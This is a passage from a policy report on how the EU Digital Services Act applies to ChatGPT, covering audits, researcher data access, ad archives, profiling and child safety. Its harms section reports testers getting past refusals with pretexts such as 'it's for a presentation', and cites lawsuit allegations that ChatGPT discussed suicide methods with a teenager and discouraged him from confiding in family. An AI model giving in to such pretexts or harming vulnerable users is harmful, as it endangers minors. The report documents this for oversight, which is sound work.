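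### Who chooses the auditor

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that companies select their own auditors. Companies also pay these auditors, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

Article 37 limits this conflict of interest. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor also cannot have sold OpenAI other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12. No auditor can stay for more than ten consecutive years. But the prospect of up to ten years of fees still gives an auditor a reason to please OpenAI, and OpenAI itself has to verify the auditor's independence before hiring it.

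According to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*, every platform except Wikipedia received a negative evaluation in the first audits, even though almost all the companies used the same three auditors. However, most companies satisfied their auditors that they had reduced systemic risks based on their existing internal processes. Auditors may therefore be strict about duties that are easy to check, such as including the right figures in a report, but more trusting about whether safeguards work, which is the more important question for ChatGPT.

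### Compliance officers inside OpenAI

Article 41 requires OpenAI to set up a compliance function independent of its operational teams. Its head must be a senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body, in effect its board. The compliance officers organise the audit, deal with the regulators and check that OpenAI identifies its risks and acts on them. The board must review the company's policies on those risks at least once a year.

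Article 41 lets the head of compliance raise concerns and warn the board, but gives them no power to stop a product launch. Managers cannot dismiss the head of compliance without the board's prior approval. The head of compliance has less protection from the board itself, which can dismiss them without a regulator's permission.

### When the reports will appear

The dates below assume that the Commission notified OpenAI on 31 August 2026. If it did so a few days later, they will all be later by about as much.

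| Latest date | What is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | First risk assessment; the compliance function and the first audited period also start | The Commission and Coimisiún na Meán |
| 28 February 2027 | First transparency report under the top-tier rules, with another at least every six months | The public |
| 31 December 2027 | Second risk assessment and first audit report | The Commission and Coimisiún na Meán |
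| 31 January 2028 | Audit implementation report, unless the audit opinion is positive | The Commission and Coimisiún na Meán |
| 31 March 2028 | Publication of the risk assessment, the measures taken, the audit report and any implementation report | The public |

The transparency reports deal mainly with content moderation and must give the number of users in each member state. Very large platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each language, but Article 42(2) does not extend this requirement to search engines. Companies now report in a common format, and the first reports in that format came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. The common format should make it easier to compare ChatGPT with Google Search and Bing.

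The risk assessment follows a slower schedule because Article 42(4) ties its publication to the audit. OpenAI must publish the assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit report.

OpenAI may not have to publish its first assessment. The European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* explains that the services designated in April 2023 had to publish only their 2024 assessments, because no audit was due in the first year. The Commission only encourages companies to publish the first one, but another answer on the same page says that companies should publish any assessments that are not yet public.

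Most of the risk assessments that companies published in the first round were their first-year assessments, which covered the year to August 2023. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* gives the deadline for that round as 25 November 2024, 19 months after designation. For ChatGPT, 19 months after designation is 31 March 2028. The public is therefore likely to see OpenAI's first assessment around then, when it will be about 15 months old and may describe models that OpenAI has already replaced.

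OpenAI can remove information from the public versions of its reports if it is confidential or if publishing it would endanger the service's security, public security or users. The European Commission wants companies to remove text only in exceptional cases, to black it out visibly and to justify each cut to the regulators. A company cannot declare a whole risk assessment confidential, and unjustified cuts may break the law. OpenAI would have a good case for hiding the exact wording of a jailbreak that still works, but a weaker one for hiding how often jailbreaks succeed.

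According to DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports*, TikTok and X blacked out some passages of their assessments in the first round, while most other companies seem to have published theirs in full, or at least without marking any omissions. The Commission objects to unmarked cuts because readers cannot tell whether anything was removed.

### A data request from application to delivery

Suppose researchers at the University of Tartu want to know which news sites ChatGPT relies on when it answers in Estonian. They could ask it hundreds of questions themselves, but only OpenAI knows what it cites to real users. Article 40(4) requires OpenAI to give non-public data to vetted researchers who are studying systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025):

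1. The researchers consult a catalogue of available data, which OpenAI must put on its website. They can also ask for data that is not in the catalogue.
2. They apply through an online portal, either directly to Coimisiún na Meán or through the Estonian coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to Ireland. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that they need the data and can keep it secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
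3. Coimisiún na Meán has 80 working days from the application to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" that specifies how and by when OpenAI must provide the data.
4. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes. It must argue either that it does not have the data or that sharing it would create significant vulnerabilities for its security or for confidential information, and it must propose an alternative. Coimisiún na Meán decides within another 15 days.
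5. If OpenAI still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. Otherwise, the mediation starts within 20 working days and lasts at most 40. If it fails, the regulator's decision stands.
6. OpenAI provides the data, together with the documentation needed to understand it, and informs the regulator within three working days.

If the researchers applied in the first week of January 2027, the request could reach OpenAI around the end of April. If OpenAI contested it at every stage, the procedure would last until about the end of August, even if the regulator met all its deadlines. OpenAI could also go to court at any time. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* warns that a company that believes a researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal as soon as it receives the request, because the time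 limits are tight.

The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is preparing for a lot of work because most of the largest services have their EU base in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their home coordinator and says the regulator assesses documents only in English or Irish. Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough.

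### What data ChatGPT could supply

The Commission's examples of data that researchers can request come mostly from social networks and online shops. They include what individual users saw, how a service chose its recommendations, the results of tests on new features and records of content moderation. For ChatGPT, the nearest equivalents would be:

- the web pages it retrieves and the ones it cites, by country and language
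- how often people click on those citations
- how often it searches without being asked
- how often it refuses requests on a given subject
- the results of trials before OpenAI releases a new model

OpenAI could supply much of this data as totals. The Tartu researchers might need only a table showing how often ChatGPT cited each news site each month, with no conversations in it.

Refusal rates are harder to measure, because someone has to decide whether a cautious, partial answer counts as a refusal. If OpenAI has never compiled the figure, it could reply that the data does not exist, which the rules accept as a possible reason for changing a request. The researchers might then have to request the conversations and count the refusals themselves.

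Aggregate figures would be of little use for some research questions. To find out whether ChatGPT encourages delusions, for example, researchers would need to read long exchanges in which people discuss their illnesses, relationships or political views. These people did not agree to take part in a study, and their conversations can identify them even with their names removed.

EU data protection law does not rule out such research. Under the 2025 regulation, Article 40(4) legally obliges OpenAI to share the personal data specified in a request, so the company could not refuse merely by citing its users' privacy. However, the researchers need their own legal basis for using the data and must assess the risks to the people in it. Coimisiún na Meán could require them to work in a secure environment from which they cannot remove the data. It will probably still find requests for totals much easier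 to approve than requests for transcripts. OpenAI might also argue that conversations without a web search are outside the designated service.

Trade secrets are likely to cause more disputes over the conditions of researchers' access to data than over access itself. Commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions, but not an automatic refusal. For instance, OpenAI might let researchers examine how it ranks sources only on the company's own computers. The difficulty would come afterwards, because vetted researchers have to publish their results and OpenAI would want to keep its ranking method secret.

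### Public data

Article 40(12) gives researchers a quicker route to data that is already public on a service. They apply directly to the company, without a regulator's approval. They do not have to belong to a university or similar research organisation, so campaign groups and other non-profits can apply. All applicants must still meet the same conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and necessity. The company must provide access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

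Access to public data under Article 40(12) is very useful for studying a social network, where most posts are public, but most of ChatGPT's output is visible only to the person who asked for it. The catalogue of custom GPTs is public, and conversations that users share by link may be too. ChatGPT generates answers only when someone asks a question, and it is unclear whether Article 40(12) would entitle researchers to submit thousands of test questions automatically. The slower route for vetted researchers therefore matters more for ChatGPT than for a service like X.

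### How researchers have fared so far

So far, the Commission has acted mostly on researchers' access to public data. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not provided adequate access, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Virkkunen said the Commission had now issued preliminary findings on researchers' access to data from four platforms.

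Inadequate access to data was also one of the reasons for X's €120 million fine in December 2025. X challenged the decision in court in February 2026 but submitted a plan in April for improving access to its public data and advertising archive. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the shopping platform AliExpress avoided a decision on this point by making binding commitments in June 2025, including on data access.

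Researchers can also sue for access to data. Brussels Signal's *Berlin NGOs sue Musk’s X over German election data access* (2025) reported that two non-profits, Democracy Reporting International and the Society for Civil Rights, took X to court for public data on possible manipulation of Germany's election. A Berlin court initially ruled for them on 6 February 2025, 17 days before the vote, which left little time for research.

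The route for vetted researchers has barely begun to work. AlgorithmWatch first applied for data on 17 February 2024, hoping to study chatbots before that year's European elections, but the Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes a 20-month wait until the rules took effect in October 2025. That same week, the group requested data on Google's AI Overviews through the German coordinator.

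AlgorithmWatch had already tested Google's AI Overviews from outside. In September 2025, AI Overviews still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, months after he had left office. In later tests, they appeared less often for political searches, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether its complaint to the German regulator had caused the change. Researchers could find out from Google's internal records.

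PPC Land (2026) reported that researchers had withdrawn six of the eight data-access applications that Germany received by the end of 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026) explains that the six applicants could use the easier route for public data instead. By June 2026, the German coordinator had forwarded three applications to Ireland, where two were still open and one had been rejected. The coordinator does not name the applicants.

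Vermeulen and Lemoine probably overstated AlgorithmWatch's progress when they wrote in September 2026 that it was already using vetted access. Earlier that year, after Coimisiún na Meán published its guidance in February, Matheson reported that the regulator had not yet ordered any company to hand over data under Article 40(4).

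## Advertising and personalised answers in ChatGPT

Article 39 of the DSA requires OpenAI to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements in ChatGPT. Article 38 requires it to offer users recommendations not based on profiling. EU lawmakers wrote both articles with lists and feeds in mind, where advertisers pick an audience and an algorithm ranks posts, products or links. ChatGPT writes a single answer and matches an ad to the conversation, so it is less clear what OpenAI has to publish or what users must be able to switch off.

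### How the ads work

OpenAI started testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and brought them to Europe on 24 August, a week before the designation. The European launch covered 31 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). They include Norway, where the DSA does not yet apply, so the archive could leave out ads that appear only there. By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion worldwide, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised*, and European businesses could buy them without going through OpenAI's sales team.

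According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, only people on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan see ads. Free users can turn ads off if they accept tighter usage limits. Each ad appears below the answer as a labelled card with the advertiser's name, a headline, a short text and a picture. OpenAI says that the ad system is separate from the chat model and does not influence answers. It also says that advertisers get totals such as views and clicks but never see the conversations.

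To choose an ad, OpenAI's system compares the current conversation with each ad's text, the web page it links to and any "context hints" from the advertiser. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* describes these hints as the conversations, topics or keywords for which a product may be relevant. The system then holds an auction that takes account of relevance as well as price. If someone asks how to restore a wooden floor, a company selling sanders could beat a travel agency that bid more. OpenAI suggests that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

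Where personalised ads are available, the system can also use a person's past chats, memories and reactions to earlier ads. OpenAI did not offer personalised ads in the EU at first. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI needs a user's consent to show personalised ads, while "generic" ads rely on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device. The choice of ad for a European user therefore depends mainly on the topic of the conversation.

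### What the archive must show

For each ad, Article 39(2) requires the archive to include:

- the content of the ad, including the product, service or brand and the subject matter
- the person or company on whose behalf it appeared, and whoever paid for it if that was someone else
- the period in which it appeared
- whether it was meant for particular groups of users and, if so, the main parameters used to include or exclude them
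- the total number of people it reached and, where applicable, figures for each member state for the groups it targeted

OpenAI must keep each entry in its ad archive until a year after the ad last appeared. People must be able to search the archive by several criteria at once, and software must be able to query it directly. The archive must not contain personal data about the people who saw an ad. If OpenAI removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the company's rules, the entry must explain the removal but leave out the ad's content and the advertiser's name.

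ChatGPT's ads appear in private conversations, unlike those on a news website, which anyone can open and see. Without an archive of these ads, outsiders would have to rely on screenshots or run large numbers of test chats to find out which companies advertise there.

In its challenge to the DSA, Amazon argued that the archive requirement should be struck down because showing the data to researchers and authorities would be enough, and because rivals could use a public archive to copy its advertisers' strategies. The General Court (2025) disagreed. It held that a public archive also lets consumers, journalists and consumer groups check for harmful advertising, and noted that Article 39 does not require companies to reveal how successful an ad was. Unless Amazon's appeal succeeds, the judgment leaves OpenAI little room to object to having an archive at all. The Commission has also enforced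 the requirement, fining X €120 million partly because of failures in its archive.

If only search is part of the designated service, OpenAI could still try to limit the archive to ads shown below answers that used web search. This would exclude few ads, because an ad would need an entry as soon as it appeared below one such answer, but OpenAI might then report fewer people reached.

### Whether context hints count as targeting

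Olaizola Rosenblat argues that the archive will be much more useful if it includes the context hints, because they would show which kinds of conversation a company wanted its ads to appear beside. She expects OpenAI to resist including them. Article 39 requires the archive to include the parameters for reaching "particular groups of recipients", and OpenAI could say that the hints describe conversations, not people.

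Suppose a mattress company gives OpenAI the hint "people whose back pain wakes them at night". A woman in Lyon asks ChatGPT to compare mattresses and mentions that her back hurts, and the company's ad appears below the answer. If context hints count as parameters, anyone could look up the ad in the archive and learn that the company had asked to reach people with back pain. Otherwise, the archive would show an ordinary mattress ad, perhaps with a note that it was not aimed at any particular group.

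OpenAI tells users that ads cannot appear near personal health topics, but its detailed rules allow some exceptions. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) exclude ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. A passing reference to such a condition does not necessarily exclude a conversation, and in April 2026 OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default from all conversations about medical advice. It generally bans ads for healthcare and medicine outside the United States, but this ban does not cover mattresses. The rules would have excluded the mattress ad if the woman had described a cancer diagnosis. The hints would help outsiders check whether advertisers were trying to reach conversations similar to those the rules exclude.

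OpenAI has described context hints to advertisers in several ways, some of which weaken the argument that the hints are only about conversations. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* states that they are not "targeting rules" and do not guarantee that an ad will reach particular conversations or audiences. However, it also advises advertisers to describe "who it helps", and suggests a hint about running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K. OpenAI's technical reference for developers, *Ad Groups*, defines the hints as "Free-form audience or placement hints".

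The lack of a guarantee should not matter much, because the test in Article 39 is whether an ad was "intended" for a particular group. An advertiser can intend to reach beginner runners even if OpenAI's system shows the ad to someone else. PPC Land reports that the advertising trade association IAB Europe includes contextual advertising without personalisation among the targeting parameters in its guidelines on DSA disclosures. Those guidelines are not law, but they make it harder to argue that matching ads to a topic is not targeting.

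The purpose of the archive also supports disclosing context hints. Recital 95 of the DSA refers to both "targeting criteria and delivery criteria", and the General Court said that the archive should help people understand why they see certain ads rather than others. European ChatGPT users see particular ads mostly because of the conversation they are having. An archive without context hints would omit the part of the explanation that the advertiser controls.

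Olaizola Rosenblat's reading is therefore convincing for hints that describe a group of people, such as people with back pain. It is weaker for a hint such as "team collaboration", another of OpenAI's examples, which names only a topic. OpenAI would have to sort the hints one by one to apply this distinction, so publishing them all would be simpler. Even then, the archive would show only where advertisers wanted their ads to appear. OpenAI's system makes the final choice of conversations, and the archive does not have to list them.

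Some of OpenAI's other tools clearly target groups of people, so the archive would have to show the main parameters. Advertisers can target places, and they can use "custom audiences" to find their existing customers among ChatGPT's users. They can exclude these customers from a campaign or multiply their bids for them by 0.1 to 10. In Europe, custom audiences probably won't be available until personalised ads are, because under OpenAI's privacy policy, using advertisers' data to select ads requires consent.

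Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to issue guidelines stating that context hints are parameters. Article 39 allows guidelines on the "structure, organisation and functionalities" of the archives, which does not clearly include defining a parameter. The Commission would also have to consult the Board, vetted researchers and the public before issuing any. It does not appear to have published guidance on chatbot ads by early December, so OpenAI will probably have to decide for itself what to include in the first version of the archive.

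An ad archive would not stop anyone from using sensitive information to choose ads. MLex's *OpenAI ads' use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026) reports that Sandro Gozi, a liberal member of the European Parliament, has asked whether existing EU rules can prevent this in AI services. The DSA's ban on ads based on profiling with sensitive data applies only to online platforms, so whether EU rules can prevent the practice in ChatGPT depends mainly on data protection law.

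### Where ChatGPT makes recommendations

Article 38 applies to "recommender systems", which Article 3(s) defines as automated systems that suggest or prioritise information, including in response to a user's search. When ChatGPT searches the web, it selects the search terms, the pages to retrieve, and which of those pages to use and which to cite. The user then sees a few paragraphs with links. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that this format makes it harder to tell which information the system prioritised than a ranked list would.

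The selection of sources still looks like a recommender system. Using four pages and leaving out the rest prioritises those pages more strongly than ranking them all would, even though users don't see a list.

OpenAI must therefore offer at least one way of selecting sources that does not rely on profiling. Article 38 uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, in particular to analyse or predict their work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. A service that uses personal data without evaluating anyone is therefore not profiling them. For example, ChatGPT is hardly evaluating someone when it remembers that they prefer kilometres to miles and converts distances accordingly.

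ChatGPT's memory can save facts about a user and draw on earlier chats. If a man in Ghent told ChatGPT last month that he had coeliac disease and now asks where to have lunch, it could search for gluten-free restaurants even if he doesn't mention the disease again. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks that using memory across sessions to shape answers should count as profiling. She is surely right in a case like this, because the system would be using stored data about his health to predict what he wants.

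### Switching off memory

Users can already turn memory off, or open a temporary chat, which neither uses memory nor adds to it. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that these controls could satisfy Article 38, but notes that ChatGPT still uses everything the person has said in the current conversation, which may include their job, health worries and politics.

On a strict reading of Article 38, OpenAI would have to offer a mode that ignored all of this when choosing sources. The General Court gave that reading some support when it described Article 38, saying that users should be able to see products selected "without any reliance on the collection of their personal data". But such a mode would make conversation almost impossible. If the man in Ghent asked for restaurants and then typed "somewhere cheaper", ChatGPT could not use his first message to work out what he meant.

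The Court was writing about a shop. Another part of its judgment suggests a more workable rule. Amazon argued that shoppers would struggle to find niche products without profiling, and the Court replied that Amazon had not explained why it could not let them search by criteria instead. A shopper who filters for size 46 shoes reveals something personal, but the shop is following an instruction. Someone who tells ChatGPT "I have coeliac disease, find me a restaurant" is giving much the same kind of instruction.

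This would allow ChatGPT to use what people say as part of their request, but not to infer anything else about them. Suppose two people with memory switched off each ask for news about a new immigration law. Earlier in the session, one complained about foreigners and the other asked how to volunteer at a refugee centre. If ChatGPT chose different newspapers for them based on a guess about their politics, that would be profiling, even though it had stored nothing from earlier sessions.

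Switching off memory is therefore probably most of what Article 38 requires, but OpenAI would also need some assurance that the model does not infer such things within a conversation and choose sources to match. A language model has no separate step for this that OpenAI could turn off. OpenAI could instead instruct the model to ignore a user's apparent views when it searches, then test whether this works by asking the same question at the end of very different conversations and comparing the sources.

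Of the two existing controls, turning memory off is the better one. A person who does so can keep using ChatGPT normally, whereas OpenAI deletes temporary chats, so they do not suit anyone who wants to return to a conversation later. Temporary chats also carry no ads, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason not to encourage people to use them all the time.

Article 38 does not require the option without profiling to be the default, so OpenAI can leave memory on for people who have not changed the setting. But under Recital 94, users should be able to reach that option directly from where they see the recommendations. A memory switch in a settings menu might not be close enough, but OpenAI could fairly easily put one next to the box where people type.

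## Children's use of chatbots and what OpenAI owes minors

The DSA's main rule on protecting children, Article 28, applies to online platforms, but the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI's obligations to minors under the DSA therefore come mostly from its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a separate law, the EU KIDS Act, which would set rules for chatbots that children can use, regardless of how the DSA classifies them.

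### How many children use chatbots

Many children use chatbots before they turn 13, the minimum age in OpenAI's terms. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents for interface, a think tank. Galissaire (2026) reports in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI tools such as ChatGPT at least once a week. Based on parents' answers, the figure was 26%. Some children may exaggerate their use, but a gap this wide suggests that many parents don't know about it.

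In an online survey of 500 people aged 11 to 17 in October 2025, a much higher share, 94%, used AI chatbots, according to the EU-backed portal Better Internet for Kids (2026). The two results are compatible because the second counts any use and includes older teenagers. An online survey is also likely to miss children who spend little time on the internet.

The largest European samples come from EU Kids Online, a research network. *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI* (Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries and interviews with 244 teenagers. The network's wider survey of 19 countries (EU Kids Online, 2026) found that children's online lives differ substantially between countries, so the French figures may not be representative of the rest of the EU.

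American figures are clearer on daily use and on ChatGPT in particular. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 found that 59% used ChatGPT and about three in ten used a chatbot daily.

### What children use them for

Children mostly use AI to look things up. The Lisbon Council's *Youth Self-Report vs Parental Estimates of AI Use (2026)* presents a Common Sense Media survey of 12- to 17-year-olds across the EU, in which 56% said they used AI to search for information or facts. Only 39% of parents thought their children did this. Parents overestimated how many children made images or videos with AI, with 47% believing their children did so compared with 27% of children who reported it.

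Il Sole 24 Ore reports that, in the Italian part of the EU Kids Online study, 45% of children who gave reasons for using generative AI said it saved time, and 43% said they could not find what they needed elsewhere. ChatGPT was described as "my new Google". The Commission's search engine label therefore fits children's main use of the chatbot quite well, even if ChatGPT answers many of their questions without searching the web.

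A sizeable minority also use chatbots for advice or company. The results vary a lot, mainly because the surveys asked different questions:

| Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|
| French 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI (2026) | 14% confide in it |
| Italian children in the EU Kids Online study | 24% have asked AI about personal concerns, and 20% about physical health or fitness |
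| 500 people aged 11 to 17 (October 2025) | 24% have friendly conversations with chatbots, 23% practise conversations with real people, 19% flirt |
| People aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland (early 2026) | Nearly half have discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot |

The last figure comes from an Ipsos BVA poll for the French privacy regulator CNIL and the insurer Groupe VYV. It includes many adults and counts anyone who had even a single conversation. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) adds that 68% of respondents found it easy to discuss issues with friends and 61% with parents, so most also had people to talk to.

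### Evidence of harm

Researchers posing as teenagers have had little trouble getting dangerous answers from ChatGPT. In *Fake Friend* (2025), the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate described setting up accounts for invented 13-year-olds and asking about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused, the testers could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. The group also put 60 prompts to the model repeatedly and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful.

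The group wrote its prompts to draw out harmful answers, so the 53% figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gives real teenagers harmful answers. But any 13-year-old could think of the excuses that worked. OpenAI has since changed its models and its rules for teenagers, so the rate is probably different now.

Later in 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford University's Brainstorm lab tested how ChatGPT and three other chatbots responded to teenagers with mental health problems. The chatbots responded fairly well to a single explicit message about suicide or self-harm but often missed warning signs scattered through a longer conversation. The missed signs are more worrying because a troubled teenager may well raise the subject indirectly.

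The evidence on emotional reliance is weaker. In the YouGov survey, 59% of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all teenagers surveyed. Galissaire warns that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out an AI companion, and that wanting to spend less time on something is not addiction.

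In a four-week experiment published in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT. Participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. However, they chose how much to use it, so the experiment does not show that heavy use made them lonely. All the participants were adults, and the results may not hold for children.

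The most serious accusations are in lawsuits. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards and broken its terms of use. The complaint quotes his conversations with the chatbot at length, so their content is less open to dispute than whether they caused his death.

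Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, faced a similar case. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. A settlement is not an admission or a finding that the chatbot caused a death.

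In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations. Seven months later, 16% of the French 11- and 12-year-olds in the YouGov survey said they regularly used AI companions. One company's ban had not kept young children away from AI companions. They may have moved to other apps or given a false age.

OpenAI's risk assessment must cover foreseeable harms as well as proven ones, and the tests and lawsuits make several harms easy to foresee. They are less useful for showing how common each harm is. OpenAI could estimate that itself by studying how its systems respond to users it believes are under 18.

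### Whether a search engine escapes Article 28

Article 28(1) requires "providers of online platforms accessible to minors" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. Article 28(2) bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors. Neither paragraph mentions search engines, so Article 28 does not apply to ChatGPT's search function.

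Article 28 may still cover the catalogue of custom GPTs, if Lorente and Gardhouse are right that the catalogue meets the definition of an online platform. The article could then apply to a custom GPT that plays a teenager's girlfriend, but it would not apply to the same role play in an ordinary chat.

The Commission's guidelines have the same limit. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes more than 60 pages of recommendations from July 2025 on how platforms can comply with Article 28, such as making minors' accounts private by default and adjusting recommender systems to show them less harmful content. According to CADE's *EU guidelines on keeping children safe online under the Digital Services Act*, a service cannot avoid the rules by declaring itself "for adults only" if young people can use it in practice.

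The guidelines also advise platforms not to switch on built-in chatbots automatically for minors, and therefore address the assistant inside Instagram but not ChatGPT. In September 2025, almost a year before the designation, *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) placed chatbots in a "regulatory grey zone" under the DSA. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies children's internet use, told the Cork Independent that the latest regulation "only partially applies" to chatbots.

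### What the search engine label costs children

The designation gives minors much of the protection that Article 28 would have provided. OpenAI's risk assessment must cover negative effects on minors and on the rights of the child. Under Recital 81, companies should consider whether minors can understand how a service works, and whether its design exploits their inexperience or encourages addictive behaviour. The measures OpenAI might take under Article 35 include age verification, parental controls and tools that help minors report abuse or get support.

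The Commission has used these duties to challenge a product's design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA (European Commission, 2026). That finding concerned TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risks, which will also apply to OpenAI. The Commission could ask OpenAI whether ChatGPT ends its answers with questions to keep children talking, just as it asked TikTok about endless scrolling.

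Labelling ChatGPT a search engine rather than a platform still has some drawbacks. Article 28 directly requires platforms to keep minors safe, and a regulator can check a platform's conduct against detailed guidelines. Article 35 leaves OpenAI more freedom to choose its measures. The Commission could draw on the guidelines, but OpenAI could object that they were written for platforms.

The loss of Article 28(2) matters less for now because OpenAI says it does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. OpenAI could change this policy without breaking Article 28(2).

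The largest gap is for chatbots that the Commission has not designated. Article 28's duties to minors apply to platforms well below the 45 million threshold, exempting only micro and small companies. But a search engine has no special duties to minors under the DSA until the Commission designates it. ChatGPT has none until the top-tier duties begin, and a smaller chatbot with mostly teenage users could go without them indefinitely.

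The dispute over ChatGPT's scope also matters more for children than for most adults. If the designation covered only search, OpenAI would have to consider whether a 14-year-old could find a dangerous diet through ChatGPT, but it might not have to consider whether she was spending every evening telling the chatbot about her weight.

### OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers

OpenAI introduced its main safeguards for teenagers after the Raine family sued. Since September 2025, a parent and a teenager have been able to link their accounts if both agree. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off memory, voice conversations or image generation. Linked teen accounts also have stricter content rules. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its systems and reviewers detect signs that the teenager is in serious danger.

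In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under these principles, the model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, such as giving users as much freedom as possible, and encourage them to seek support from people offline. The model can fail to follow these principles, and the best way to test whether it does would be in long conversations, where Common Sense Media found the most problems.

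Parental controls depend on parents knowing about them and on teenagers cooperating. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler found in October 2025 that he could get around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. His test does not show how many teenagers do this, but the method needs no technical skill. In the YouGov survey, only 32% of French parents felt they had enough support to help their children with generative AI, and 42% said they had none.

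OpenAI's age prediction partly addresses this problem because it does not rely on a parent. OpenAI began introducing it in January 2026 and said it would reach the EU some weeks later. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, how old the account is, when they are usually active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If the estimate is under 18 or uncertain, ChatGPT applies stricter rules on subjects such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, self-harm and extreme dieting. Adults placed under these rules by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

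Age prediction has little information about a new account, which has no history. It may therefore work worst in the situation Fowler tested, unless OpenAI treats every new user as a possible minor. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version is annoyed and can appeal, but a 14-year-old mistaken for an adult loses the protection and has no reason to complain.

The most useful figure for the risk assessment would be the share of teenagers the system misclassifies as adults, by age and country. OpenAI could measure this with volunteers whose ages it knows. A single accuracy rate for all users would be of very little use, because most users are adults and a system that classified everyone as an adult would still look accurate.

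### The privacy objection to age checks

To keep children out of part of a service, a company has to find out which users are adults, so everyone may have to give up some privacy. Identity documents and face scans are attractive to thieves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company that handled its customer support, including appeals against age decisions. The privacy objection is stronger for ChatGPT than for most services, because people may tell it things they would not want linked to their name.

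Under Article 28(3) of the DSA, platforms do not have to process extra personal data to work out whether a user is a minor, but Article 35, which suggests age verification, contains no similar provision.

The EU has responded by separating proof of age from proof of identity. The European Commission has released a technical blueprint for age verification, which Better Internet for Kids describes as user-friendly and privacy-preserving, and the Council of the EU's *How the EU protects minors online* lists an EU-wide age verification app among recent measures. Users prove their age once, for example with an identity document, and the app then tells a website that they are old enough without revealing their name or date of birth.

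This is good protection against document leaks by OpenAI or its contractors, since they would never receive the documents. It does not help adults without a suitable document or phone, and a child could borrow a parent's phone. People who worry about being watched might still find an anonymous proof of age less intrusive than age prediction, which requires OpenAI to infer their age from how they use the chatbot. OpenAI could offer the app as an alternative to a selfie for adults who want to leave the teenage version.

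### Proposals for a minimum age

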